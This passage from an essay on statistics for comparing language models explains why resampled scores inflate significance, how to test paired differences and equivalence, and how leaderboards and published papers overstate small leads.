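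*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) reports a much larger experiment with real neural networks that labelled words in text, for instance as the names of people or places. For each of seven tasks, Reimers and Gurevych trained the same network 100,000 times, changing only the random seed, and randomly split the trained networks into two groups, as if they came from different training methods. They first compared one network from each group with a bootstrap significance test. Depending on the task, 11% to 34% of the pairs differed significantly. Choosing the best of 50 networks on a separate development set before each comparison reduced this only slightly, to between 9% and 29%.

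They don't blame the bootstrap test for this, because two networks trained with different seeds often do differ in quality, and the test can detect that. The mistake is to conclude that one training *method* is better when the data contain only one network trained with each method.

Reimers and Gurevych then applied Welch's t-test to the scores of 25 separately trained networks from each group. The false-positive rate was between 4.6% and 5.2% on all seven tasks. Essentially the same calculation gave 40.2% on cstorm125's composites, but the 30 composites all came from the same eight runs, whereas each of the 25 scores came from a new network. Welch's test is sound when the scores are independent, so the fault in the 200,000-score comparison lies in the data used for the test.

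### What the synthetic designs leave out

Morris and colleagues stress that a simulation gives results only for the scenarios it includes. In cstorm125's simulation, the two equal models have the same chance of success on every question. Two real models with equal accuracy would be better at different questions, so the choice of questions would affect which one came out ahead. Suppose each model always beats the other on a different 1% of the questions in the wider pool, and the two are identical on the rest. The test on 30 fresh runs would then report a difference about 41% of the time, as often as the faulty method did with the exact copy, because fresh runs support a claim only about those 4,000 questions. The paired t-test would still report a difference about 5% of the time.

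Zhou and colleagues tested this narrower claim for individual scores by simulation, using data that imitated five runs each of three real models on 99 programming problems. Intervals based only on the variation between runs contained the true accuracy on those 99 problems 91.3% to 94.5% of the time, but the accuracy on the wider pool of problems only 12% to 48% of the time.

The better copy is also unusually easy to detect because it gains 40 questions and loses none. Adapting a real model usually makes some answers worse. If the copy gained 3% of the questions and lost 2%, it would still lead by 1 point, but the power of the paired t-test with eight runs would fall from over 99% to about 69%.

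Indeed's design is unrealistic in a different way, because its texts hardly differ in difficulty. Differences between texts account for only about 2.5% of the variance in single marks, compared with about 73% in cstorm125's simulation and between 59% and 95% for the models that Zhou and colleagues measured. Using five runs instead of one cut the width of Indeed's interval by 53%, but the reduction would be about 11% if the share were 74%, the median for Zhou's models. The ranking of the sound and overcautious methods should therefore apply to more realistic data better than the size of the gains does.

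Both simulations also treat the questions as unrelated. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested what happens when they are related, using real answers from models that choose one option from a list. Bodner measured the differences between two ways of writing a request, grouped the questions by their correct option, and randomly decided for each group whether to reverse the sign of all its differences. This made the true average effect zero but still allowed questions in the same group to be correlated. Intervals that treated the questions as independent showed a significant effect 38% to 46% of the time, at a nominal 5%. Resampling whole groups reduced this to between 8.5% and 8.8%, and a variant that gives each group a random weight reduced it to about 5%. A paired test on individual questions can therefore be as misleading as cstorm125's composites if the questions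 are strongly related.

Leaderboards usually compare more than two models. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) ran 2,000 simulations of four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing each of the six pairs of models at the 5% level produced at least one significant difference in 19.2% of the simulations. Six independent tests would give 26%, but these tests aren't independent because each model appears in three pairs. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced the rate to 4.2%. A repeated-measures analysis of variance, which uses a single test of whether all four models are equal, found a significant difference in 5.2% of the simulations.

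## What published model comparisons and leaderboards show

Some published papers also treat resampled scores as new observations, and several include enough detail to redo the calculation with the real sample size. The examples below don't show how common the mistake is.

### 496 comparisons on 100 maths problems

Butler, Kozodoi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, studied whether language models do better when a prompt tells them to reconsider their answers. They ran ten models with zero, one and three rounds of this "reflection", and also ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 with two settings of its built-in reasoning, for a total of 32 configurations and 496 possible pairs. The mathematics test used 100 problems drawn at random from MATH500.

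As an appendix describes, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples of each configuration's answers and computed the accuracy on each sample. They then used Welch's t-test to compare these accuracies for every pair of configurations. All but 26 of the 496 differences were significant at the 1% level.

The mistake is easy to overlook because there are 100 resampled scores and also 100 problems. A t-test on each configuration's 100 marks would be reasonable. But each resampled score is already an average of 100 marks, so a t-test on those scores divides by √100 a second time and makes the standard error ten times too small.

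Sonnet 3.7 scored 86% after one round of reflection and 88% after three. The table compares three ways of testing that difference.

| Method | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores on 100 problems, unpaired | Lead of 2 points, 95% interval −7.3 to 11.3 | 0.67 |
| Exact McNemar test, if only two answers changed | Two gained, none lost | 0.50 |
| Welch's test on 100 resampled scores each | t ≈ 4.2 | 0.00004 |

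The second row is the most favourable case for a real improvement, because any other pattern of answers with the same two scores would give a larger p-value. It is also plausible, since Butler and colleagues found that reflection on the maths problems never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Even so, its p-value is 0.5, the chance that two coin tosses land the same way.

The resampled scores vary by chance, so t would not be exactly 4.2 every time, but Welch's test would call this 2-point difference significant at the 1% level in about 95% of attempts. Near these scores, a lead of only about 1.2 points is enough, whereas an ordinary unpaired test needs about 9 points even at the 5% level. Scores on 100 problems move in whole points, so the faulty test does little more than check whether two configurations got different totals. If two configurations were equally good and their marks had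 a correlation of 0.5, it would still find a difference at the 1% level about 72% of the time. The 26 exceptions, which include several pairs of Claude 3.5 Haiku variants, are probably ties and near-ties.

Butler and colleagues also ran a Nemenyi test, which compares average ranks and allows for the number of comparisons, and 71% of the differences were significant. The test probably used the same resampled scores, in which case it is not an independent check. With 32 configurations and 100 sets of results, the usual form of the test requires average ranks to differ by about five places for significance at the 5% level. If the 100 sets were the problems themselves, five places would correspond to a gap of about 31 percentage points, because a right answer always ranks 16 places above a wrong one. Most of the scores in the paper's main discussion lie between 64% and 93%, so 71% of the pairs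 are unlikely to have been that far apart. With resampled scores, the required difference in rank shrinks as the analyst draws more of them, falling to half a place at 10,000 per configuration.

The paper's largest findings don't depend on these tests. One round of reflection raised Amazon's Nova Micro from 22% to 71% on 100 problems, a difference of eight standard errors. It raised Sonnet 3.7 from 74% to 86%, which has a p-value of 0.03 in an unpaired test, and 0.0005 in a paired test if reflection made no correct answers wrong. Smaller differences are less certain. Sonnet 3.7 scored 93% with its larger reasoning budget and 88% with three rounds of reflection, but the unpaired p-value for that gap is 0.23. The paper recommends settings by their position on curves of accuracy against response time, and reports that all the models on those curves differ significantly, so this uncertainty matters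 to a reader choosing a configuration.

The paper also indicates how much scores on 100 problems can vary. In the main results, Nova Micro starts at 22% and reaches 71% after one reflection. In the analysis of how answers change between rounds, it starts at 30% and reaches 64%. A new run or a new sample of problems could easily produce differences of that size.

### A preference of 52.39%

Lin and Zhang (2026) used far more resamples in *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning*. Their system, EROS, edits a picture to evoke a more positive or negative emotion. They mainly compare it with a system they call LMS, which uses OpenAI models to plan the edits. In six experiments, people judged the edited images or the ideas behind them.

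Lin and Zhang state in their statistical section that "Welch's two-tailed t-test" always means a test between two bootstrapped distributions. They drew 5,000 bootstrap means for each condition and entered them into the test. They report every p-value below 0.001 as "p < 10⁻³" and mention 10⁻⁴⁰ as an example of the exact values this replaces.

In one experiment, participants rated edits by both systems, and each system could try up to five times per picture. When both succeeded on the same attempt, participants chose the edit that better preserved the original. They chose EROS's edit 52.39% of the time, which the paper reports as significantly above 50% (p < 0.001).

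After attention checks, 35 participants remained, with 20 pictures each, so there were at most 700 choices. With 700 independent choices, a preference of 52.39% has a 95% interval of 48.7% to 56.1% and a p-value of 0.21. The actual number of choices was smaller because participants chose only when both systems succeeded on the same attempt. If the two systems' successes were independent, there would have been about 400 choices and the p-value would be about 0.34. The same preference would need about 1,700 independent choices to reach a p-value of 0.05.

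With 5,000 bootstrap means, by contrast, t is about 89 if the test compares them with a fixed 50%, or about 63 if it compares them with a second set of means with the same spread.

The paper's other p-values come from the same method, but the consequences vary by result. The next table recalculates several of them, using the largest number of trials that the paper's figures allow. For the second experiment, that number is inferred from the total of 33,380 trials across all six experiments, which implies that each of its 51 recruits compared EROS with each rival on 15 pictures, or 765 trials per rival. "Real photographs" are unedited pictures that already have the intended emotion, and XDream is a system that searches for better edits by trial and error.

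| Result, reported at p < 0.001 | Trials, at most | Ordinary 95% interval | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EROS preferred to LMS, first experiment: 52.39% | 700 | 48.7% to 56.1% | 0.21 |
| EROS preferred to LMS, second experiment: 51.81% | 765 | 48.3% to 55.4% | 0.32 |
| EROS preferred to real photographs: 51.05% | 765 | 47.5% to 54.6% | 0.56 |
| Real photographs ahead of EROS after five attempts: 98.00% against 97.02% | 765 | −0.6 to 2.5 points | 0.22 |
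| EROS ahead of LMS on the first attempt: 74.90% against 69.42% | 700 | 0.8 to 10.2 points | 0.02 |
| EROS preferred to XDream: 68.08% | 765 | 64.8% to 71.4% | below 0.001 |
| EROS's concepts chosen from three sets: 78.31%, against 33.3% by chance | 204 | 72.7% to 84.0% | below 0.001 |

The four small differences are no longer significant, but the large ones remain convincing. EROS's lead on the first attempt has a p-value of 0.02, which is moderate evidence; a p-value below 0.001 would be strong. Pairing the two systems' results for each picture might strengthen the evidence. Accounting for several judgements by the same person would probably weaken it, because the paper finds that people have stable personal preferences about such edits.

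The faulty tests provide no evidence about whether EROS works well or badly, so a reader has to judge it from the raw difference and the number of trials.

The paper's standard errors are sound, which makes this easier. In another experiment, 44 participants each judged whether 100 short descriptions were positive or negative, and they agreed with the intended emotion 90.32% ± 0.45% of the time. The formula for 4,400 independent judgements gives the same standard error of 0.45 points. The mistake came later, in Welch's test, which divided this standard error by √5,000, or about 71. Lin and Zhang have also released their raw data, so others can repeat the tests with the participant as the unit of analysis.

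A similar mistake can affect error bars. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) reports error bars calculated by dividing the resamples' standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. If the resamples are average scores, their standard deviation is already the standard error, and dividing it again would make the bars 20 times too short with 400 cases. It isn't entirely clear from the paper what the researchers calculated. For their significance tests, they instead resampled the differences between two models on shared cases 10,000 times and corrected for the 15 comparisons among six models.

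### Thirty-five prompts for every table

A sample's nominal size can also be inflated when every answer is real. In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on ten datasets of questions about tables. They presented each table in seven formats, such as HTML and JSON, with its structure either unchanged or altered in one of four ways, such as shuffling the rows. This gave 35 prompts per example. Nine datasets had 100 examples each, and therefore 3,500 scores per model. The tenth had 79 examples and 2,765 scores per model.

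Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared models using software from Ackerman and colleagues, which picks a test according to the type of data and whether the scores are paired. It applied a paired Wilcoxon test, treating each combination of example and prompt as one observation. Within single datasets, some pairs of models did not differ significantly. When the researchers combined the ten datasets, all 91 pairs differed significantly, yet nearly every effect size (paired d) was below 0.5. They suggest that the large sample may explain the contrast.

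Sample size is part of the explanation, but the p-values and effect sizes were also combined in different ways. The software combines p-values using their harmonic mean, which for ten datasets is

p = 10 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₁₀)

Small p-values dominate this formula. If one dataset has a p-value of 0.001 and the other nine have a p-value of 1, the combined p-value is 0.01. A single dataset with a p-value below 0.005 is enough to bring it under 0.05. A significant result therefore means that two models differ on at least one dataset, but doesn't show that either is better overall.

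The combined effect size is an average of the ten values of d, weighted by precision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both score 0.50 overall, but Claude leads by 0.68 to 0.60 at classifying table columns, and GPT-4o leads by 0.43 to 0.37 at writing summaries that answer a query. Because d has a sign, these differences partly cancel in the combined d, while both count as evidence in the combined p-value that the models differ. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ "significantly" with a d near zero, even with a modest sample.

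A difference with a d below 0.5 can still be important. For example, if one model leads by 20 percentage points and the two disagree on 35% of the answers, paired d is only 0.36.

The more serious problem is that the 3,500 observations come from 100 examples. If a model misunderstands a table in one format, it will often misunderstand it in another. How much this matters depends on the correlation between prompts, r, which measures how similar the difference between two models tends to be across the 35 versions of an example. The 3,500 scores carry about as much information as 3,500/(1 + 34r) independent scores. The false-positive rates below are for a paired t-test at the 5% level between two models that are equally good at questions of this kind.

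| Correlation between prompts | Equivalent independent observations | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1,300 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 450 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 64% |
| 1 | 100 | 74% |

The paper doesn't report this correlation, but one of its findings suggests it is well below 1. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measured how consistently different selections of examples and prompts ranked the models. Fifty examples with two prompts each were about as reliable as 100 examples with one prompt. The additional prompts therefore provide information, as fresh runs do. But in the table, even a correlation of 0.05 more than quadruples the false-positive rate.

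Another analysis in the same paper uses the examples themselves as the sample. The researchers resampled 100 examples from each dataset 1,000 times and counted how many pairs of models had confidence intervals that did not overlap. The share was 38% on the dataset that separated the models least and 79% for the whole benchmark, compared with 100% in the significance tests. About a fifth of the comparisons therefore look much less certain in this analysis, although non-overlap is a strict criterion and a good paired test would probably separate more of the pairs.

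As with repeated runs, the remedy is to average the 35 scores for each example and test the 100 averages. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems generated from templates, similarly treats each template as one observation. It resamples the templates 10,000 times to calculate each interval. To compare two models, it randomly reverses the signs of the differences between their scores 100,000 times to see how large an average difference chance would produce. These simulations don't increase the sample size, which is still the number of templates.

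*EngTrace* also uses Welch's t-test soundly. To measure how much worse a model does on hard problems, it compares the model's average scores on 58 easy templates with those on 34 advanced ones. Welch's test is appropriate because the two groups are separate and, for nine of the eleven models, scores vary more among the advanced templates, so the test needs to allow unequal variances. The sample sizes in the formula are the numbers of templates, 58 and 34.

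### How many questions a leaderboard needs

All these cases overstate the amount of evidence in a sample. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, approaches the problem from the other side and calculates how many questions a benchmark would need to distinguish two models reliably. For an observed lead δ, that number is

N* = (2.80 × σ_D / δ)²

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the differences between the two models on each question. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of size δ. Dividing the actual number of questions N by this requirement gives the resolution ratio, q = N/N*. Kotawala calls a lead resolved when q is at least 1.

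For models A and B, the per-question score differences have a standard deviation (σ_D) of 0.374, so an analyst would need about 2,740 questions (N*) to reliably detect a mean difference (δ) of 0.02. Their benchmark has 500 questions, which is 0.18 of that number (q).

The ratio is a restatement of the paired test, since q equals (t/2.80)², and Kotawala acknowledges that for a single pair it adds nothing to the p-value. It does give a more practical unit, a number of questions, which a benchmark's builders can act on. It is also stricter than an ordinary test, since a lead that is just significant at the 5% level has a q of about 0.49, and a q of 1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. An unresolved lead, with a q below 1, can therefore still be significant, and it doesn't mean that the models are equal.

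Kotawala first applied the ratio to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The five models formed ten pairs on each task.

| Lead | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 3 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 |
| All | 40 | 11 |

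These tasks have between about 1,200 and 10,000 questions. On the largest, HellaSwag, Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions and Llama alone on 249. One version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, so whether the lead is significant at the 0.05 level depends on the version used. Resolving a difference this small would take about 20,000 questions.

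The second analysis covered the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking were unresolved. The table shows these four pairs and, for comparison, the models ranked 7 and 8.

| Ranks | Lead in points | Only higher-ranked right / only lower-ranked right | Exact McNemar p-value | Questions needed (N*) | q |
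|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.10 | 32 / 20 | 0.13 | 34,092 | 0.35 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.08 | 1,449 / 1,439 | 0.87 | 2,727,127 | 0.004 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.91 | 352 / 242 | 0.000007 | 4,628 | 2.6 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 787 / 684 | 0.008 | 13,086 | 0.92 |
| 9 and 10 | 0.22 | 1,227 / 1,200 | 0.60 | 314,370 | 0.04 |

Three of the four unresolved leads are not significant by any usual standard. The other, rank 8's lead over rank 9, has a p-value of 0.008, which many researchers would accept. It is nearly as large as rank 7's lead over rank 8 but needs almost three times as many questions, because the models ranked 8 and 9 disagree far more often. The very large values of N* are rough, since an observed lead of ten questions could easily have been zero or negative.

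Kotawala checked the formula by resampling real results for three pairs of models with larger leads. With N* questions, McNemar's test detected the lead 80% to 83% of the time, close to the target of 80%. Three of the five power calculators that Kotawala examined make it easy to get half the correct number, because they return a sample size for one of two independent groups. In one worked example, multiplying this size by 1 minus the correlation between the models to account for pairing gives 515 questions, when the correct answer is 1,028.

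The results become less certain if questions in the same subject are related. Allowing for this across MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The fourth-ranked model leads the fifth by 6.6 points, a lead that would take only 433 questions to resolve if they were independent. It takes 13,621 when the calculation allows for subjects, because the size of the lead varies so much between them.

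This correction is appropriate if the 14 subjects represent a wider range, but unnecessary if a reader cares only about those 14. The number of unresolved pairs also depends on how the analyst groups the questions. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, and grouping by difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. With so few subjects, the exact count of six matters less than the general point that a lead can come from a few subjects.

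A smaller test of the study's newest models gave a similar result. In May 2026, Kotawala tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions, then dropped every question on which any model returned an error. On the remaining 1,350, the 2.8-point gap between Llama and DeepSeek was statistically unresolved. The discarded questions may have differed from the rest, so this result is only an illustration.

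Resampling can make even the closest of these leaderboard results look certain. The models ranked 6 and 7 on MMLU-Pro are ten questions apart out of 12,032. If an analyst drew 200,000 resampled scores for each model and ran Welch's t-test on them, t would be about 59. Yet detecting a true lead of that size 80% of the time would require a benchmark of about 2.7 million questions.

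## What a report of a model comparison should contain

Few benchmark papers give readers enough information to judge one model's lead over another. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from academic papers and found that statistical testing was rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and that the reviewers selected them from 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024. The 2025 review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review, so practice may differ for those.

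Claims that two models are equally good tend to be even less well supported. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one that stores its numbers with fewer bits so that it costs less to run) performs as well as the original. None came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a loss would count as negligible, or with the question-by-question results a reader would need to check the claim. Ten were not quantified.

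### The order of the results

For a comparison of two models, I would put the results in this order.

1. The raw difference, with both scores. Readers can convert percentage points directly into extra correct answers per hundred. Close to 100%, they also need the two counts of failures.
2. The 95% interval for the difference. A separate interval for each score is a poor substitute, because two such intervals can overlap even when one model is clearly ahead.
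3. The smallest difference that matters. Comparing it with the interval shows whether the result would change a decision.
4. Any standardised effect size, with its denominator. Cohen's d for models A and B is 0.05 or 1.14 depending on which spread the analyst divides by, so the number is useless without that detail.
5. The p-value, with the name of the test. It depends on both the size of the difference and the amount of data, so it makes sense only to a reader who already knows them.

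*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026), a tutorial for engineering students, recommends a similar order and also puts the test result last. Its example sentence reports that one way of scheduling computer jobs cut completion times by 63% to 92% across 30 random seeds, with p below 10⁻⁸, but leaves out the interval that this order calls for. With 30 pairs, the smallest possible p-value from the test used is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so a result this close to the minimum shows only that nearly every seed favoured the same method.

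### Questions, runs and resamples

A report should also state separately the number of distinct questions, runs per model and resamples. The analyst who obtained a t of 361 for A and B could truthfully write "n = 200,000", and readers could not tell that there were 500 questions. Krishnamachari describes the same mistake in network research, where a student simulates a million packets in one run and uses a million as the sample size in the standard error formula.

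A report should state what was resampled (questions, answers, passages or whole runs) and whether both models shared each draw. *PaperCritic* (2026), which presents a model trained to judge the soundness of research papers, does this well. It reports 100,000 resamples of 100 test papers, with the same papers drawn for every model. Its model led DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.82 points, with an interval from −0.75 to 12.62, which is wide because there were only 100 papers.

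If answers are marked right or wrong, the report should also give the number of questions that only the first model got right and the number that only the second did. Readers can use these counts and the total number of questions to recompute the paired interval and McNemar's test. The counts also show changes that can't be seen in the scores. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, but the median share of questions whose mark changed was 12%. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, and in 128 of those the models still got different questions right.

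A conference checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) covers part of what a report should contain. It requires authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

### Setting the smallest difference that matters

The best basis for choosing the smallest difference that matters is cost. Suppose a company sends a model a million requests a year, each failure costs $2 to fix, and switching models would cost $10,000. The switch pays for itself within a year if it prevents 5,000 failures, so the smallest difference in failure rate that matters is 0.5 percentage points. For a company with the same costs but 100,000 requests a year, it would be 5 points.

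Without cost figures, an analyst can set the equivalence margin as a fraction of the current error rate. A margin of one tenth of that rate is 2 points at 80% accuracy and 0.1 points at 99%. A fixed margin of 2 points would treat accuracies of 99.0% and 99.9% as equivalent, although the second model fails a tenth as often.

Run-to-run noise gives a sensible lower limit for the margin, but it doesn't show which larger differences matter. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) evaluated an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B model on 25,282 questions, then repeated the evaluation both with the same set-up and with different software or hardware. The model's score moved by at most 0.14 points, although 1.3% to 2.8% of the marks changed. A team that accepts such shifts when it changes servers has little reason to choose a smaller margin.

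Kübler and colleagues' main results show that quite small differences in accuracy can be statistically significant. When they ran Llama 3.3 70B with part of its working memory stored in 8-bit numbers, its accuracy on 20,282 questions fell by 0.29 percentage points. About 850 answers switched between right and wrong, for a net loss of 58 correct answers. The same loss over a million similar requests would mean about 2,900 extra failures. Kübler and colleagues criticise an informal rule that losses of up to 2% are negligible, because it does not account for the number of questions or how often the models disagree.

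Their abstract says that losses of 0.3% can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation, which is a little strong for this case. The p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test for losses, and would be about 0.05 in a two-sided test. The evidence of real degradation is much stronger for another compressed version of the same model, which lost 0.61 points (p = 0.00001). They also point out that a slightly worse model can still be worth using if it is faster.

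Other recent papers base their margins on the data or the scale. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human annotators typically disagree by more than that. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses twice the tolerance measured in its own experiments. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to compare eight top models, because the gap to the next group was 30 to 48 points. I find this argument weak, since a 5-point difference may matter a great deal to someone choosing among those eight. The paper does repeat the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

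The analyst should fix the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because it can determine whether two models count as equivalent. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a comparison of language-model designs, five of ten pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 on the paper's error measure, and all ten were equivalent at 0.03. An analyst who set no margin in advance can report the smallest margin the data would satisfy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and calls the result an exclusion bound, which rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence.

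### An equivalence test

An ordinary test with few questions will miss most differences, so a large p-value does not show that two models are equally good. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the models differ by at least the margin, and supports a claim of equivalence only if that assumption is rejected. The standard version, TOST, consists of two one-sided tests.

Suppose one model scores 80.0% and another 80.8%, each on its own set of 50,000 questions, and the margin is 2 points. The standard error of the difference is

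√(0.8 × 0.2/50,000 + 0.808 × 0.192/50,000) = 0.0025, or 0.25 points

1. The ordinary test divides 0.8 by the standard error and gets 3.2, for a p-value of about 0.001. The models differ.
2. The first one-sided test asks whether the true lead could be 2 points or more. The statistic is (0.8 − 2)/0.25, or −4.8, and the p-value is about one in a million.
3. The second asks whether the leading model could really be 2 points or more behind. The statistic is (0.8 + 2)/0.25, or 11.2, and the p-value is far smaller still.
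4. Both one-sided p-values are below 0.05, so the models are equivalent within ±2 points.

Checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin gives the same verdict more quickly. Here it does, running from 0.4 to 1.2 points. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate. The same data would fail with a margin of ±1 point, so a report should always state the margin when it calls two models "equivalent".

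Krishnamachari uses the stricter 95% interval, which can change a close result. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), listeners rated two systems on a five-point scale, and the margin was 0.25. The 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which fell within the margin, so the systems passed. A 95% interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.25 and reach the margin.

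For A and B on 500 questions, the 90% interval for the paired difference runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points. It includes zero and extends past the 2-point equivalence margin, so the evaluation establishes neither a difference nor equivalence. The next table shows the four possible outcomes for this margin.

| | 90% interval inside ±2 points | 90% interval extends beyond ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 | The models differ, but by too little to matter: 80.0% and 80.8% on 50,000 questions | The models differ, perhaps by enough to matter: Sonnet 3.7 with and without a round of reflection, 86% and 74% on 100 problems |
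| p of 0.05 or more | Any difference is too small to matter: the models ranked 6 and 7 on MMLU-Pro, ten questions apart out of 12,032 | Unresolved: A and B, 82% and 80% on 500 questions |

Of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, 1,207 are unresolved because they neither showed a significant difference nor passed the equivalence test with the same margin. Another 379 differed significantly without passing, and 121 passed. The totals imply that 11 of those 121 also differed significantly.

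Singh also calculates how many questions an equivalence test needs if the two models are in fact equally good:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s / margin)²

where s is the square root of the share of questions on which the models disagree. A and B disagree on 14%, which is also the median that Singh found for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,164 questions for an 80% chance of success. This number is too low. Between equally good models, the observed difference can stray too far in either direction, so 0.842 should be 1.282. The requirement is then about 3,000 questions, and 2,164 would give only a 60% chance. All of Singh's published requirements need the same increase of about 39%.

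Resampled scores invalidate an equivalence test just as they do Welch's test. If two models both scored 80% on 500 questions, an analyst who entered 200,000 resampled scores for each would find them equivalent to within about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Correcting for many comparisons

When a paper reports many tests, some will be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positives, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits their expected share of the reported findings and so misses fewer real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/k, the second with 0.05 × 2/k and so on, where k is the number of tests. The last p-value at or below its threshold and all smaller p-values count as findings.

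Kübler and colleagues tested 13 altered models. On their test that pools all the questions, six had p-values below 0.00002, and the seventh-smallest p-value, for the 0.29-point loss, was 0.025. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/13, or about 0.004, so only the first six pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the seventh p-value is 0.027, so the loss just passes. If the analyst also counts the four reruns of the unchanged model, there are 17 tests, the seventh threshold drops to 0.021, and the loss no longer passes. A report therefore has to specify both the correction and the comparisons counted.

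The number of tests grows quickly. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) gives the example of eight models with five prompts each, which makes 780 pairs to compare. Arawjo considers the Bonferroni correction too strict in such cases because comparisons on the same questions are strongly related, and recommends procedures that account for this.

A claim that eight models are all equivalent to one another needs no correction for multiple comparisons. All 28 pairs have to pass the equivalence test, so adding pairs makes a false claim harder to support.

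### Current guidance

Official documents leave much of this unspecified. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document for AI evaluations on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment as a draft until the end of March 2026. Arawjo complains that official calls for confidence intervals don't explain which methods suit small evaluations.

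Individual researchers have been more specific. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for language models in software engineering. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) offers a worked case and presents PSALM, a system that scores how closely a model's writing resembles a copyrighted work.

| | Krishnamachari | Ortin | Scharrenberg and Sun |
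|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference that matters | Margin fixed in advance for claims of equivalence | Authors judge practical relevance; no margin | ±0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Effect size | Natural units first, standardised as a supplement | Standardised measure required beside the raw difference | Cliff's delta; Cohen's d only for comparison with other work |
| Many comparisons | Bonferroni or Benjamini–Hochberg | No rule in the default protocol | Bonferroni |

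Ortin's standard is the most complete on how the answers were generated, covering the model version, temperature, prompts, date, number of runs and tokens used. Its example compares Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. Ortin kept adding runs until the 95% interval for each model's average was at most one point wide, which took 30 runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen. Gemini led by 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6.

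That interval applies only to these 164 problems, as Ortin explains, and more runs would narrow it further. Wang's HumanEval measurements suggest a margin of error of very roughly 2 to 4 points when the result is extended to similar problems. An 11-point lead would exceed that margin, but a 1-point lead with an equally narrow interval would not. The standard would be safer if it required authors to say whether their interval covers only the problems tested or also similar ones.

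Scharrenberg and Sun trained models on old Dutch literature, made them "unlearn" part of it, and tested whether they had returned to their original behaviour. Their equivalence margin of 0.1 is half the distance between two adjacent categories on the scale. This margin is clear and easy to apply, but it is based on the design of the scale, not on any legal or commercial consequence. The original Dutch-language model averaged only 0.08 for stylistic similarity to the works it would later have to unlearn, so a model with twice that similarity could still pass as equivalent.

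The guides also disagree about the bootstrap. Krishnamachari recommends it as the default for intervals. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo advises against them at that size.

### Whether to keep p-values

White and colleagues would drop p-values for simulation results. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, object more broadly to dividing results into significant and non-significant. In earlier studies, McShane and Gal told researchers that patients in one group had lived 8.2 months on average and those in another 7.5, and asked which group had lived longer. Researchers were much more likely to answer correctly when the reported p-value was below 0.05, although it has no bearing on the question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude also changed their answers when the p-value crossed the usual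 thresholds.

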